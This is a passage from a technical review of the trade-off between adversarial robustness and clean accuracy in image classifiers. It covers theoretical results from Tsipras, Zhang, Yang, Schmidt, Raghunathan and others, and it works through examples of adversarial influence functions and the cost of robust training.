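With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses x₁.

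An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift every weak feature by ε towards the wrong class, which shifts their average by ε. Changing the sign of x₁ would take a budget of at least 1.

| Attack budget ε | Accuracy using the average | Accuracy using x₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.72% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

At ε = 2η = 0.06, the weak features of an attacked input look exactly like those of the opposite class. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for budgets of 2η or more, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

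$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The factor comes from inputs on which x₁ and the weak features point to different classes. Without an attack, 5% of inputs have this conflict, and the weak features are right. Under attack, 95% of inputs have it, and x₁ is right. The conflicting inputs look the same in both situations but the correct answers are reversed, so the share that a classifier gets wrong without an attack is the share it gets right under attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, which is a fifth of the conflicting ones. A fifth of 95% is 19%. (Making the mistakes on inputs without a conflict would gain far less.)

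This argument does not depend on the type of classifier or the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues also showed how training affects a linear classifier in this setting when η is slightly larger. Minimising the clean loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss makes the classifier ignore the weak features, so clean and robust accuracy are both 95%.

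The result depends on the budget. At ε = 0.01, the average is the better choice even under attack. The construction therefore proves that a permanent trade-off is possible, but whether photographs have one depends on how fragile their useful features are at the usual budgets.

### Fragile features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in real images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change:

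$$\mathbb E[\,y f(x)\,]>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and fragile. To test whether ordinary networks learn such features, the researchers built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person:

1. Take a training image, for example of a cat, and pick a target class, for example "ship".
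2. Change the image slightly, within a small budget, until an ordinary network classifies it as a ship.
3. Label the changed image "ship", although it still looks like a cat.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered images with their real labels.

When they chose the targets at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave each class a fixed target, so that every cat was labelled a ship, for example. Anything a person can see in those training images points to the wrong answer, but the network still reached 43.7%.

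The small changes must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify genuine images. This is strong evidence that fragile features exist and that networks use them, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a network would lose without them, because robust features may carry the same information. Ilyas and colleagues describe a setting in which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

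Some adversarial examples do not depend on fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Fixing a blind spot need not reduce accuracy.

Measurements by Tsipras and colleagues fit the idea of fragile features, but they also fit another explanation. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.20%. Adversarial training with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 reduced this to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%. Accuracy would fall this way if a larger budget made more features fragile. But a larger budget also makes the robust classifier harder to learn from a limited training set, which would lower accuracy too.

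### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the errors instead of the features. An attack succeeds either because the classifier was already wrong about the clean input, or because the input was correctly classified but close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push it across. This gives an exact identity for every classifier:

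$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error R_bdy is the share of clean inputs that it gets right but that are within ε of its decision boundary. For example, the robust WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has a natural error of 7.56% and a boundary error of 25.13%, which add up to a robust error of 32.69%.

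Neither part is easy to minimise directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore bounded both parts with a smooth loss. Suppose there are two classes, y = ±1, and the sign of a score f(x) determines the answer. Let φ be a loss such as the logistic loss, log₂(1 + e^(−a)), which is large when a is negative. They proved that

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb E\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

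R_φ(f) is the expected value of φ(f(x)y), a star marks the lowest value any function can achieve, and λ is any positive number. The function ψ depends only on φ and converts excess loss into excess error. The last term covers the boundary error because an input near the boundary has some x′ within reach whose score is zero or has the opposite sign. The product f(x)f(x′) is then zero or negative, so every such input contributes a value of at least 1 to the average. Some distributions come arbitrarily close to the bound, but it may be loose for images.

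TRADES, the training method from the last section's vision-transformer sweep, comes from this bound. It leaves out ψ⁻¹ and minimises

$$\min_f\ \mathbb E\Big[\phi\big(f(x)y\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the clean loss, and the second penalizes unstable outputs. The penalty doesn't use the label, and it counts for more when λ is small. With more than two classes, the usual implementation drops λ and multiplies the penalty by the TRADES weight instead.

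The identity alone doesn't imply a trade-off, since a classifier might reduce its boundary error without making more mistakes on clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which this is impossible. The input is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between negative and positive over intervals of width ε. With ε = 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, inputs from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

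| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the stripes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The classifier that follows the stripes is never wrong on clean inputs, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring stripe. For example, moving a positive input from 0.34 to 0.29 changes the classifier's output to "negative". The constant classifier is the most robust one possible, but it is wrong half the time.

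The trade-off arises because the stripes are as narrow as the budget ε. If the two classes were more than 2ε apart, a classifier could place its boundaries midway between them and have no error of either kind. The example therefore applies to photographs only if images of different classes lie within about 2ε of each other.

### The distances between classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures the ℓ∞ distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. The four include SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

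| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest training distance divided by 2ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of noisy images and duplicates with contradictory labels. In the closest pair of differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images, at least one pixel value differs by 54 out of 255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each pixel value by at most 8, so perturbing both images can't make them identical.

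Yang and colleagues used this separation to construct a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After an attack that moves it by less than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer does not change.

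Tsipras and colleagues' distribution doesn't satisfy this condition. Its two classes overlap because the weak features follow normal distributions, which are unbounded, and x₁ is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification results from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

They also showed that a standard architecture can represent such a classifier, at least on the images in the dataset. To prove that suitable parameters exist, they deliberately gave a WideResNet access to the CIFAR-10 test images during training, and it reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on them.

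### Why existence does not make it learnable

Measured separation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any finite set of distinct images is separated at some distance, whatever the labels. If someone labelled the CIFAR-10 images at random, the nearest-class classifier would still get all of them right, but it would be useless for new images. The ℓ∞ distance is also the largest of 3,072 differences in pixel values, so even two photographs of the same kind of object are usually far apart. But Yang and colleagues found that the real labels give better separation than random ones, which suggests that distance carries at least some information about class.

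The construction also assumes that we know every possible member of each class. In practice we have only a sample, and a new photograph of a cat may well be closer in pixel values to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. So we can know that a boundary exists in the gap between cats and dogs without knowing where the gap is.

The same paper's experiments show how large this problem is. When a WideResNet learned from the CIFAR-10 training images alone, adversarial training gave the following accuracies:

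| | Training images | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without an attack | 99.84% | 83.51% |
| Under a ten-step attack | 93.45% | 43.51% |

The network fit the training images almost perfectly, with hardly any trade-off, but this did not carry over to new images. With ordinary training, the gap between training and test clean accuracy was only about 6 points. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any one of them, narrowed the gaps between training and test accuracy. For TRADES with a weight of 6, it raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. These figures come from single runs, so the difference in clean accuracy may be chance. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

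### Too few examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In its model, inputs with label y = ±1 follow a normal distribution around yθ\*, where θ\* is an unknown d-dimensional vector of length √d. Each coordinate has standard deviation σ = c·d^(1/4), where c is a small constant.

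One example is enough for high clean accuracy. A single pair (x, y) gives the vector w = yx, which is θ\* plus noise, and the classifier labels every new input by the sign of its inner product with w. The θ\* part contributes about d to this inner product in the correct direction, while the random part is of order σ²√d = c²d. When c is small enough, the error is at most 1%.

An ℓ∞ attacker can reduce the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w. Most of this sum comes from the noise in w and is of order σd = c·d^(5/4). The attack therefore overwhelms the correct score of d once ε is larger than roughly d^(−1/4), which is small when d is large. Averaging yx over n examples reduces the noise in w by a factor of √n. The robust score stays positive when n is at least of order

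$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, for budgets up to ¼. They also proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error of any algorithm is close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

How much extra data robustness needs depends on the data and the classifier. In their second data model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, and linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values before classifying undoes small changes, so a single example is again enough. Most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or nearly white, which probably explains why robustness is much easier on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

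This theory explains why robust accuracy is low on test images, but not why clean accuracy falls. In the first model, one example already gives high clean accuracy, and averaging more examples only improves it.

### Correct labels that raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how limited data can also raise clean error. They found that adding even correctly labelled examples to a training set can increase that error when many different models fit the data perfectly and training has to settle on one.

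Their simplest example is a linear model with three weights and no noise. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), so the correct output is the input's first coordinate plus its third. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, measured by the sum of their squares.

- With one training example, the input (0, 0, 1) with output 1, the smallest weights that fit are (0, 0, 1). The third weight is right, the second happens to be right, and the first is off by 1.
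- Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1. The first two weights must then sum to 1, and the smallest choice is ½ each. The weights become (½, ½, 1). The first is closer to the truth, but the second is now wrong.

The effect on clean error depends on how much each coordinate varies in the data. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 1 and 9, the expected squared error rises from 1 to ¼·1 + ¼·9 = 2.5. The error rises whenever the second mean square is more than three times the first.

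Raghunathan and colleagues generalised this to any number of training and added examples. Let v be the part of the true weights that the added examples newly determine, w the part that remains undetermined, and Σ the matrix of mean squares and mean products of the input coordinates. Adding the examples reduces the clean error by

$$v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

The first term is the benefit of the new information and is never negative. The second can be negative, because the correction may extend into directions that the data don't determine. In the example, v = (½, ½, 0) and w = (½, −½, 0). The first term is 2.5 and the second is −4, so the error rises by 1.5.

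A curve-fitting problem illustrates the same effect for adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, and the few training points lie roughly along a straight line. Ordinary training fits a straight line, which is a good approximation everywhere. Each step of the staircase is flat, so a slightly shifted copy of a training point has the same correct value as the original. Adversarial training requires the curve to pass through these copies too, so it has to be flat around every training point. The smoothest curve that does this is far from the staircase in regions with little data.

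In this explanation, the model class contains a model that is both accurate and robust, and every label is correct. The clean error rises only because the data don't determine all the weights. Once they do, w is zero and the clean error no longer rises. Linear regression without noise differs greatly from a neural network, but networks also fit their training data almost perfectly, and many settings of their weights would do so. Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy for the linear case uses extra unlabelled data, a strategy that later work on networks has developed much further.

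### Models that are too simple

A trade-off can also arise when the model class contains accurate classifiers and robust ones, but none that is both. Suppose 40% of the data lie at (−1, 0) and another 40% at (1, 0), all labelled negative, while the remaining 20% lie at (0, 0.1) and are labelled positive. The classes are 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so a classifier could label every point correctly even under perturbations of up to 0.3.

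A linear classifier separates the classes with a straight line. To classify all three points correctly, the line must pass through the narrow space between the positive point and the segment joining the two negative ones. A vertical shift of 0.1 can then move any of the points across the line, so this classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The most robust linear classifier labels every point negative and scores 80% on both. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest of the three points scores 100% on both, so the 20-point loss in accuracy comes entirely from the restriction to straight lines.

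Nakkiran (2019) developed this argument in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity*. As Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, describe the result, all linear classifiers for a particular problem satisfy

$$(\text{robust error})+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ \ge\ 1$$

for some γ > 0. If γ were ½, a clean error of 1% would force a robust error of at least 90%. In Nakkiran's view, such a loss of accuracy shows that the model class is not complex enough. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) also finds a trade-off between clean and robust error for linear models, where exact calculation is possible.

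Overly simple models can't explain every trade-off, because Tsipras and colleagues' theorem holds for all classifiers, so a more complex model would not help with their distribution. It is also doubtful that large networks are too simple for CIFAR-10. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that networks can fit even randomly labelled images, and a network that Yang and colleagues trained on the test images classified nearly all of them correctly under attack. But both facts concern fixed sets of images, and a network could fit 60,000 images robustly and still be unable to represent a robust classifier for all photographs. Whether architectures of ordinary size are too simple therefore remains an open question.

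### Changing the definition of robust error

Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, traced the trade-off to the usual definition of robust error, which compares the model's answer on the altered input x + δ with the label of the original input x. Under this definition, a model must give the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the correct answer changes. They proposed comparing the model's output on x + δ with the true label probabilities at x + δ instead.

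Under this definition, the striped example has no trade-off. When the attacker moves 0.34 to 0.29, the correct label becomes "negative", and the classifier that follows the stripes predicts this label. More generally, a model that outputs the true label probabilities at every point minimises both errors.

The new definition makes sense when an attack changes what the input is, as can happen to some images at the usual budgets. It is less convincing for Tsipras and colleagues' distribution. An attacker with a budget of 2η makes the weak features look like those of the opposite class, so the most probable label at the altered input is usually wrong for the original object. The new definition would count a classifier that gives this label as correct, although the attacker has fooled it.

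Nobody knows the true label probabilities at an attacked photograph, because the data contain few or no such images. A person would still call an altered picture of a cat a cat. Redefining robust error removes the trade-off where the old definition required the wrong answer, but a classifier still can't rely on information that an attacker can easily change.

### How far a small budget moves the best classifier

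If a permanent trade-off exists, its size presumably depends on the budget. Morris and colleagues proved in October 2026 that the most robust classifier stays close to the most accurate one when the budget is small. They compare two regions of the input space: A₀, where the most accurate classifier answers "positive", and A_ε, where a classifier with the lowest possible robust error does. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the space,

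$$\text{distance}(A_\varepsilon,A_0)\ \le\ \begin{cases}C\sqrt\varepsilon & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ may have corners}\\ C\,\varepsilon & \text{if the boundary is smooth}\end{cases}$$

The result covers attacks in any norm, with a notion of smoothness that depends on the norm. It makes several assumptions:

- There are two classes, and a classifier can be any region at all, so the model class imposes no limit.
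- Data can occur everywhere, with continuous densities.
- One class becomes clearly more likely than the other as we move away from the boundary of A₀. The difference in density must grow at least in proportion to the distance.

An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), which hardly shrinks as ε decreases when the inputs have many dimensions. The new exponents do not depend on d, although the constant C does. The paper also gives examples in which the rates appear to be the best possible.

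A one-dimensional case shows how this works. Suppose a test gives values around −1 for sound parts and around +1 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and 80% of parts are sound. The most accurate rule calls a part faulty above 0.693. If an attacker can shift the value by ε, the most robust rule uses the threshold

$$t_\varepsilon=\frac{\ln 4}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The threshold is 0.730 for ε = 0.05 and 0.770 for ε = 0.1, so doubling the budget roughly doubles the shift. At ε = 0.1, the clean error rises only from 11.21% to 11.25%, while the robust error falls from 12.81% to 12.76%. The clean error rises so little because both classes are almost equally likely near the old threshold, so either answer there is wrong about equally often. If half the parts were faulty, both thresholds would be 0, and robustness would not increase the clean error at all.

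This is consistent with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, because they fix the budget at twice the size of the weak features, whereas the new theorem fixes the distribution and lets the budget shrink. The constant C may be so large that the bound is useless at realistic budgets.

The version for finite data requires even more: the number of examples must grow at least like ε^(−3d/2), which is more than 10^6,900 for CIFAR images and a budget of 8/255. The assumption that data can occur everywhere also fits badly with the empty space that Yang and colleagues measured between image classes. The theorem supports the general idea that a small budget should reduce accuracy only slightly, but it gives no estimate of the reduction for photographs.

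### Which costs would remain?

With unlimited data and an unrestricted model class, there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness if one classifier achieves both the lowest possible clean error and the lowest possible robust error. Such a classifier always exists when the classes are more than 2ε apart. It can also exist when the classes overlap, as in the example with equal numbers of sound and faulty parts. If no such classifier exists, more training data or a different model cannot remove the trade-off for that data distribution and ε.

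| Cause of the cost | Would unlimited data remove it? | Would a richer model class remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The most accurate features are fragile | No | No |
| The label changes within the budget | No | No |
| The training data leave too much undetermined | Yes | Not by itself |
| The model class contains no classifier that is both accurate and robust | No | Yes |

The shortage of examples that Schmidt and colleagues describe belongs with the third cause, although in their model it lowers robust accuracy rather than clean accuracy.

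For photographs at the usual perturbation budgets, most of the accuracy now lost to robust training can probably be recovered. The main evidence is that Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was almost perfect on clean training images but lost its accuracy on new ones. Raghunathan and colleagues add that people classify slightly altered images without difficulty, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned this kind of argument, because networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks and may owe that advantage to fragile features. If so, a robust network might match people but still be less accurate than the best ordinary network. The permanent loss could then be a few percentage points, about the size of the remaining gap for the best robust models.

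Varying the amount of training data should help show whether robustness must reduce accuracy, but early experiments gave conflicting results. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the number of labelled images grows, and inferred that it could vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when examples are scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduces it when they are plentiful. Neither experiment went beyond the standard training sets, so they cannot show what happens with far more data.

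## How far does a small attack move the best parameters?

Every point on a trade-off curve takes a separate round of adversarial training. For small attacks, we can start from an ordinary model and estimate, with much less computation, how far adversarial training would move the parameters and how much the clean loss would rise. Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*, call the rate at which the parameters move as the attack budget grows the adversarial influence function, and suggest using it to choose between models. The estimate becomes exact as the budget shrinks to zero, so to use it in practice we need to know how small the budget has to be.

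*Influence functions and regularity tangents for efficient active learning* (Eaton, 2024) traces influence functions to robust statistics, where they measure how much an estimate changes when one data point gets slightly more weight. If the estimate minimises an average loss, its rate of change is −H⁻¹∇_θℓ, where ∇_θℓ is the gradient of that point's loss with respect to the parameters and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. For a simple mean, this is the point's distance from the mean. Koh and Liang brought the method to neural networks in 2017. They used it to design attacks on training data and to identify important features, according to *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ban, 2024). The same calculus applies when a training input moves instead of gaining weight. A small shift δ in one of n inputs moves the best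 parameters by about −H⁻¹∇_x∇_θℓ δ/n.

### The derivation

Adversarial training shifts all the inputs at once, each in the direction that most increases its loss. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average clean loss on the training set, and θ̂_ε those that minimise the average adversarial loss. The derivation has three steps.

1. **Danskin's theorem.** At θ̂_ε, no small change in the parameters lowers the adversarial loss. Danskin's theorem lets us compute the gradient of that loss while holding the worst attack δ_i on each input fixed, so

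$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\hat\theta_\varepsilon;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)=0$$

2. **Taylor expansion.** Both δ_i and θ̂_ε − θ̂ are small, so we can expand each gradient around the original input and the original parameters. The leading term, the average clean gradient at θ̂, is zero because θ̂ minimises the clean loss. Without the higher-order terms, this leaves

$$H(\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\hat\theta;x_i,y_i)\,\delta_i\approx0$$

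3. **Hölder's inequality.** Write g_i for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x_i. For a small attack, the loss rises by about g_i·δ_i. Hölder's inequality says that this is at most ‖δ_i‖_p‖g_i‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker reaches this maximum with δ_i = εφ_i, where φ_i is the worst direction.

Dividing by ε and letting it shrink to zero gives the adversarial influence function:

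$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\Phi,\qquad \Phi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\hat\theta;x_i,y_i)\,\phi_i$$

The worst direction depends on the norm. Under the ℓ2 norm it is the gradient scaled to length 1, and under the ℓ∞ norm it is the sign of each component of the gradient. For a gradient of (3, −4), the worst ℓ2 direction is (0.6, −0.8), which raises the loss by 5ε, and the worst ℓ∞ direction is (1, −1), which raises it by 7ε.

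A small attack adds about ε‖g_i‖_q to the loss on each input, so the adversarial loss is roughly the clean loss plus ε times the average size of the input gradient. Φ is the gradient of that average with respect to the parameters, so it measures how strongly the attack pushes them away from the minimum of the clean loss. H measures how sharply the clean loss curves around that minimum, and the parameters move furthest in directions where it is nearly flat.

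The first step needs a little more care than it gets in the published proofs. A lemma in both the 2019 and the 2020 paper states that the gradient is zero for every worst attack, even when several attacks tie. That is false in general. If the loss is θδ and δ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is |θ|. Its minimum is at θ = 0, where all the attacks tie, but the gradient is δ, which is zero for only one of them. The step is sound when the worst attack is unique. For small enough ℓ2 attacks, it is unique on every input whose gradient is not zero. (For ℓ∞ attacks, no component of the gradient may be zero.)

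### What the movement costs

The cost of robustness Δ, the rise in clean loss from one end of the trade-off curve to the other, follows from a second expansion. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small movement of the parameters raises it only through the curvature:

$$\Delta\approx\tfrac12(\theta^*_\varepsilon-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta^*_\varepsilon-\theta^*)\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,\Phi^\top H^{-1}\Phi$$

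Doubling a small attack budget therefore doubles the movement of the parameters and quadruples the cost.

In their 2019 paper, Deng and colleagues use one Hessian for the training data, H_t, and another for the evaluation data, H_e. The quadratic form becomes Φᵀ H_t⁻¹ H_e H_t⁻¹ Φ, and they bound it using the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the two matrices:

$$\frac{\lambda^e_{\min}}{(\lambda^t_{\max})^2}\,\|\Phi\|^2\ \le\ \Phi^\top H_t^{-1}H_eH_t^{-1}\Phi\ \le\ \frac{\lambda^e_{\max}}{(\lambda^t_{\min})^2}\,\|\Phi\|^2$$

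These bounds are too wide to be very useful. For example, if both matrices have eigenvalues from 0.1 to 10 and Φ has length 1, the bounds are 0.001 and 1,000. If the two matrices are identical, the form simplifies to ΦᵀH⁻¹Φ, which must lie between 0.1 and 10. That is still a hundredfold range, so in practice we need to know the direction of Φ as well as its length.

On a finite test set, the parameters that minimise the training loss don't exactly minimise the test loss. The test loss therefore has a slope at those parameters, and moving them changes it by a term proportional to ε as well as one proportional to ε². *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) includes the ε term, but the sample version of Δ in the two papers by Deng and colleagues omits it. With n training examples, the slope is typically of order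 1/√n. For a very small ε, the ε term outweighs the ε² term. It can have either sign, so a slight attack during training may lower the test loss.

The same expansion gives the shape of the whole trade-off curve for small attacks. With mixing weight ξ, the parameters move by −ξεH⁻¹Φ, so compared with the ordinary model, the clean loss rises by ξ²Δ and the adversarial loss falls by (2ξ − ξ²)Δ. At ξ = 1, which gives the most robust model, both changes equal Δ. At ξ = 0.5, the clean loss rises by Δ/4 and the adversarial loss falls by 3Δ/4. If the approximation holds, choosing ξ = 1 is therefore usually a poor trade-off.

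### A worked example

Suppose y = 2x + noise, where x and the noise are independent standard normal variables. The model predicts θx, and the loss is (y − θx)². Ordinary training on unlimited data finds θ = 2, where the clean loss is 1.

At θ = 2 the prediction error is just the noise, and we need three quantities:

- The second derivative of the clean loss, H, is 2.
- The gradient with respect to the input is −4·noise, so the worst direction is −sign(noise). The attacker moves x down when the noise is positive and up when it is negative.
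- The mixed derivative is 4x − 2·noise. Multiplying by the worst direction gives 2|noise| − 4x·sign(noise). The second part averages to zero, so Φ = 2√(2/π) ≈ 1.596.

The influence is therefore −1.596/2 = −√(2/π) ≈ −0.798. Every 0.1 of attack budget should lower the best slope by about 0.08.

We can check this because the exact adversarial loss is easy to write down. The attacker can increase the absolute error by ε|θ|, so the loss on each input becomes (|y − θx| + ε|θ|)². Averaged over the data, this is

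$$L_\varepsilon(\theta)=s^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\varepsilon|\theta|\,s+\varepsilon^2\theta^2,\qquad s^2=1+(2-\theta)^2$$

Minimising it numerically gives the exact values below.

| Budget ε | Predicted slope | Exact slope | Predicted rise in clean loss | Exact rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.920 | 1.914 | 0.0064 | 0.0074 |
| 0.5 | 1.601 | 1.459 | 0.159 | 0.293 |

The formula underestimates the loss of accuracy by about 14% at ε = 0.1 and by almost half at ε = 0.5. Most of the shortfall comes from the last term, ε²θ², which lowers the slope further but is left out of a first-order calculation. The predicted shape of the trade-off curve is still fairly accurate at ε = 0.1. With ξ = 0.5, the exact solution has 29% of the full accuracy loss and 78% of the full robustness gain.

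An attack is small enough for the formula to work when the largest change it can make to the prediction, ε|θ|, is well below the typical prediction error, which is about 0.8 in this example. The attack can change the prediction by up to 0.2 at ε = 0.1 and by up to 1 at ε = 0.5. For a model with smaller errors, the formula stops working at smaller changes to the prediction.

Deng and colleagues ran a similar check in 2020, on a linear regression with two inputs and 500 data points. They trained robust models with projected gradient descent and compared how far the parameters moved per unit of ε with the formula's prediction. The discrepancy shrank as ε decreased. They couldn't take ε very close to zero, because small optimisation errors become large when divided by ε.

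### More features, more flexible models and noisy inputs

The 2020 paper uses the formula to study how the cost depends on the model. For linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of variance σ_x², an ℓ2 budget of b, and errors whose sign is uncorrelated with the inputs, the cost is

$$\Delta\approx \frac{b^2\,(\mathbb E|\text{error}|)^2}{\sigma_x^2}$$

A model that fits badly therefore pays more for robustness. (In the paper's appendix the worst direction has the wrong sign, so the weights would grow under attack instead of shrinking. The cost depends on the square, so it is unaffected.)

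Deng and colleagues then consider data with M relevant features, whose true coefficients are random with variance 1. A model that uses only m of the features treats the rest as noise. The cost is then roughly proportional to

$$m\big((M-m)\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\big)$$

With M = 100 and both variances equal to 1, this is m(101 − m). The table gives the cost in units of 2ε²/π.

| Features used | Clean loss | Cost of robustness |
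| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 91 | 910 |
| 50 | 51 | 2,550 |
| 90 | 11 | 990 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

The accuracy lost in exchange for robustness rises until the model uses about half the features, and then falls. This agrees with earlier experiments, as the paper describes them, in which the accuracy loss first grew and then shrank as models got larger.

However, the rise depends on how we measure the attack. Deng and colleagues set the budget to b = ε·E‖x‖, which is ε times the average norm of the inputs. On MNIST, where the average ℓ2 norm is 9.21, their ε of 0.01 means an ℓ2 budget of about 0.09. In the feature example, the average norm grows like √m, so models with more features face a larger attack. If we fix the ℓ2 budget instead, the factor m disappears and the attack's effect only falls as the model uses more features. With a fixed ℓ∞ budget the factor returns, because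 an attacker who can change every feature by ε does more damage when there are more features. The hump is therefore relevant to the usual ℓ∞ attacks on images, but is not a general property of larger models.

Models with 1 feature and with all 100 have the same Δ in the table, although their clean losses are 100 and 1.

Another theorem compares linear with quadratic models when the true relation is y = β₁ᵀx + (β₂ᵀx)² + noise. It states that the linear model loses more accuracy if the quadratic part is strong, because the linear model's errors include the part it can't express, and less if the quadratic part is weak enough relative to the number of inputs. The second claim can't be right as stated, because its condition doesn't involve β₁. When β₁ is very large, a small ℓ2 attack moves almost every input along the same line. The quadratic model's loss of accuracy then depends only on the noise,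 while the linear model's errors also contain the quadratic part, so the linear model loses more. The mistake is in the proof, which treats an average of squared lengths as a lower bound on the squared length of an average. The general conclusion that a more flexible model may lose either more or less accuracy still holds, since the quadratic model can lose more when β₁ is small compared with the noise.

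Adding random noise to the inputs, as in the defence called randomized smoothing, has two opposing effects. It increases the curvature H, which reduces the movement of the parameters, but it also makes the predictions worse, which increases the push from the attack. Let t be the variance of the added noise divided by that of the inputs, and B the variance of the true signal divided by that of the original noise. The cost changes by a factor of

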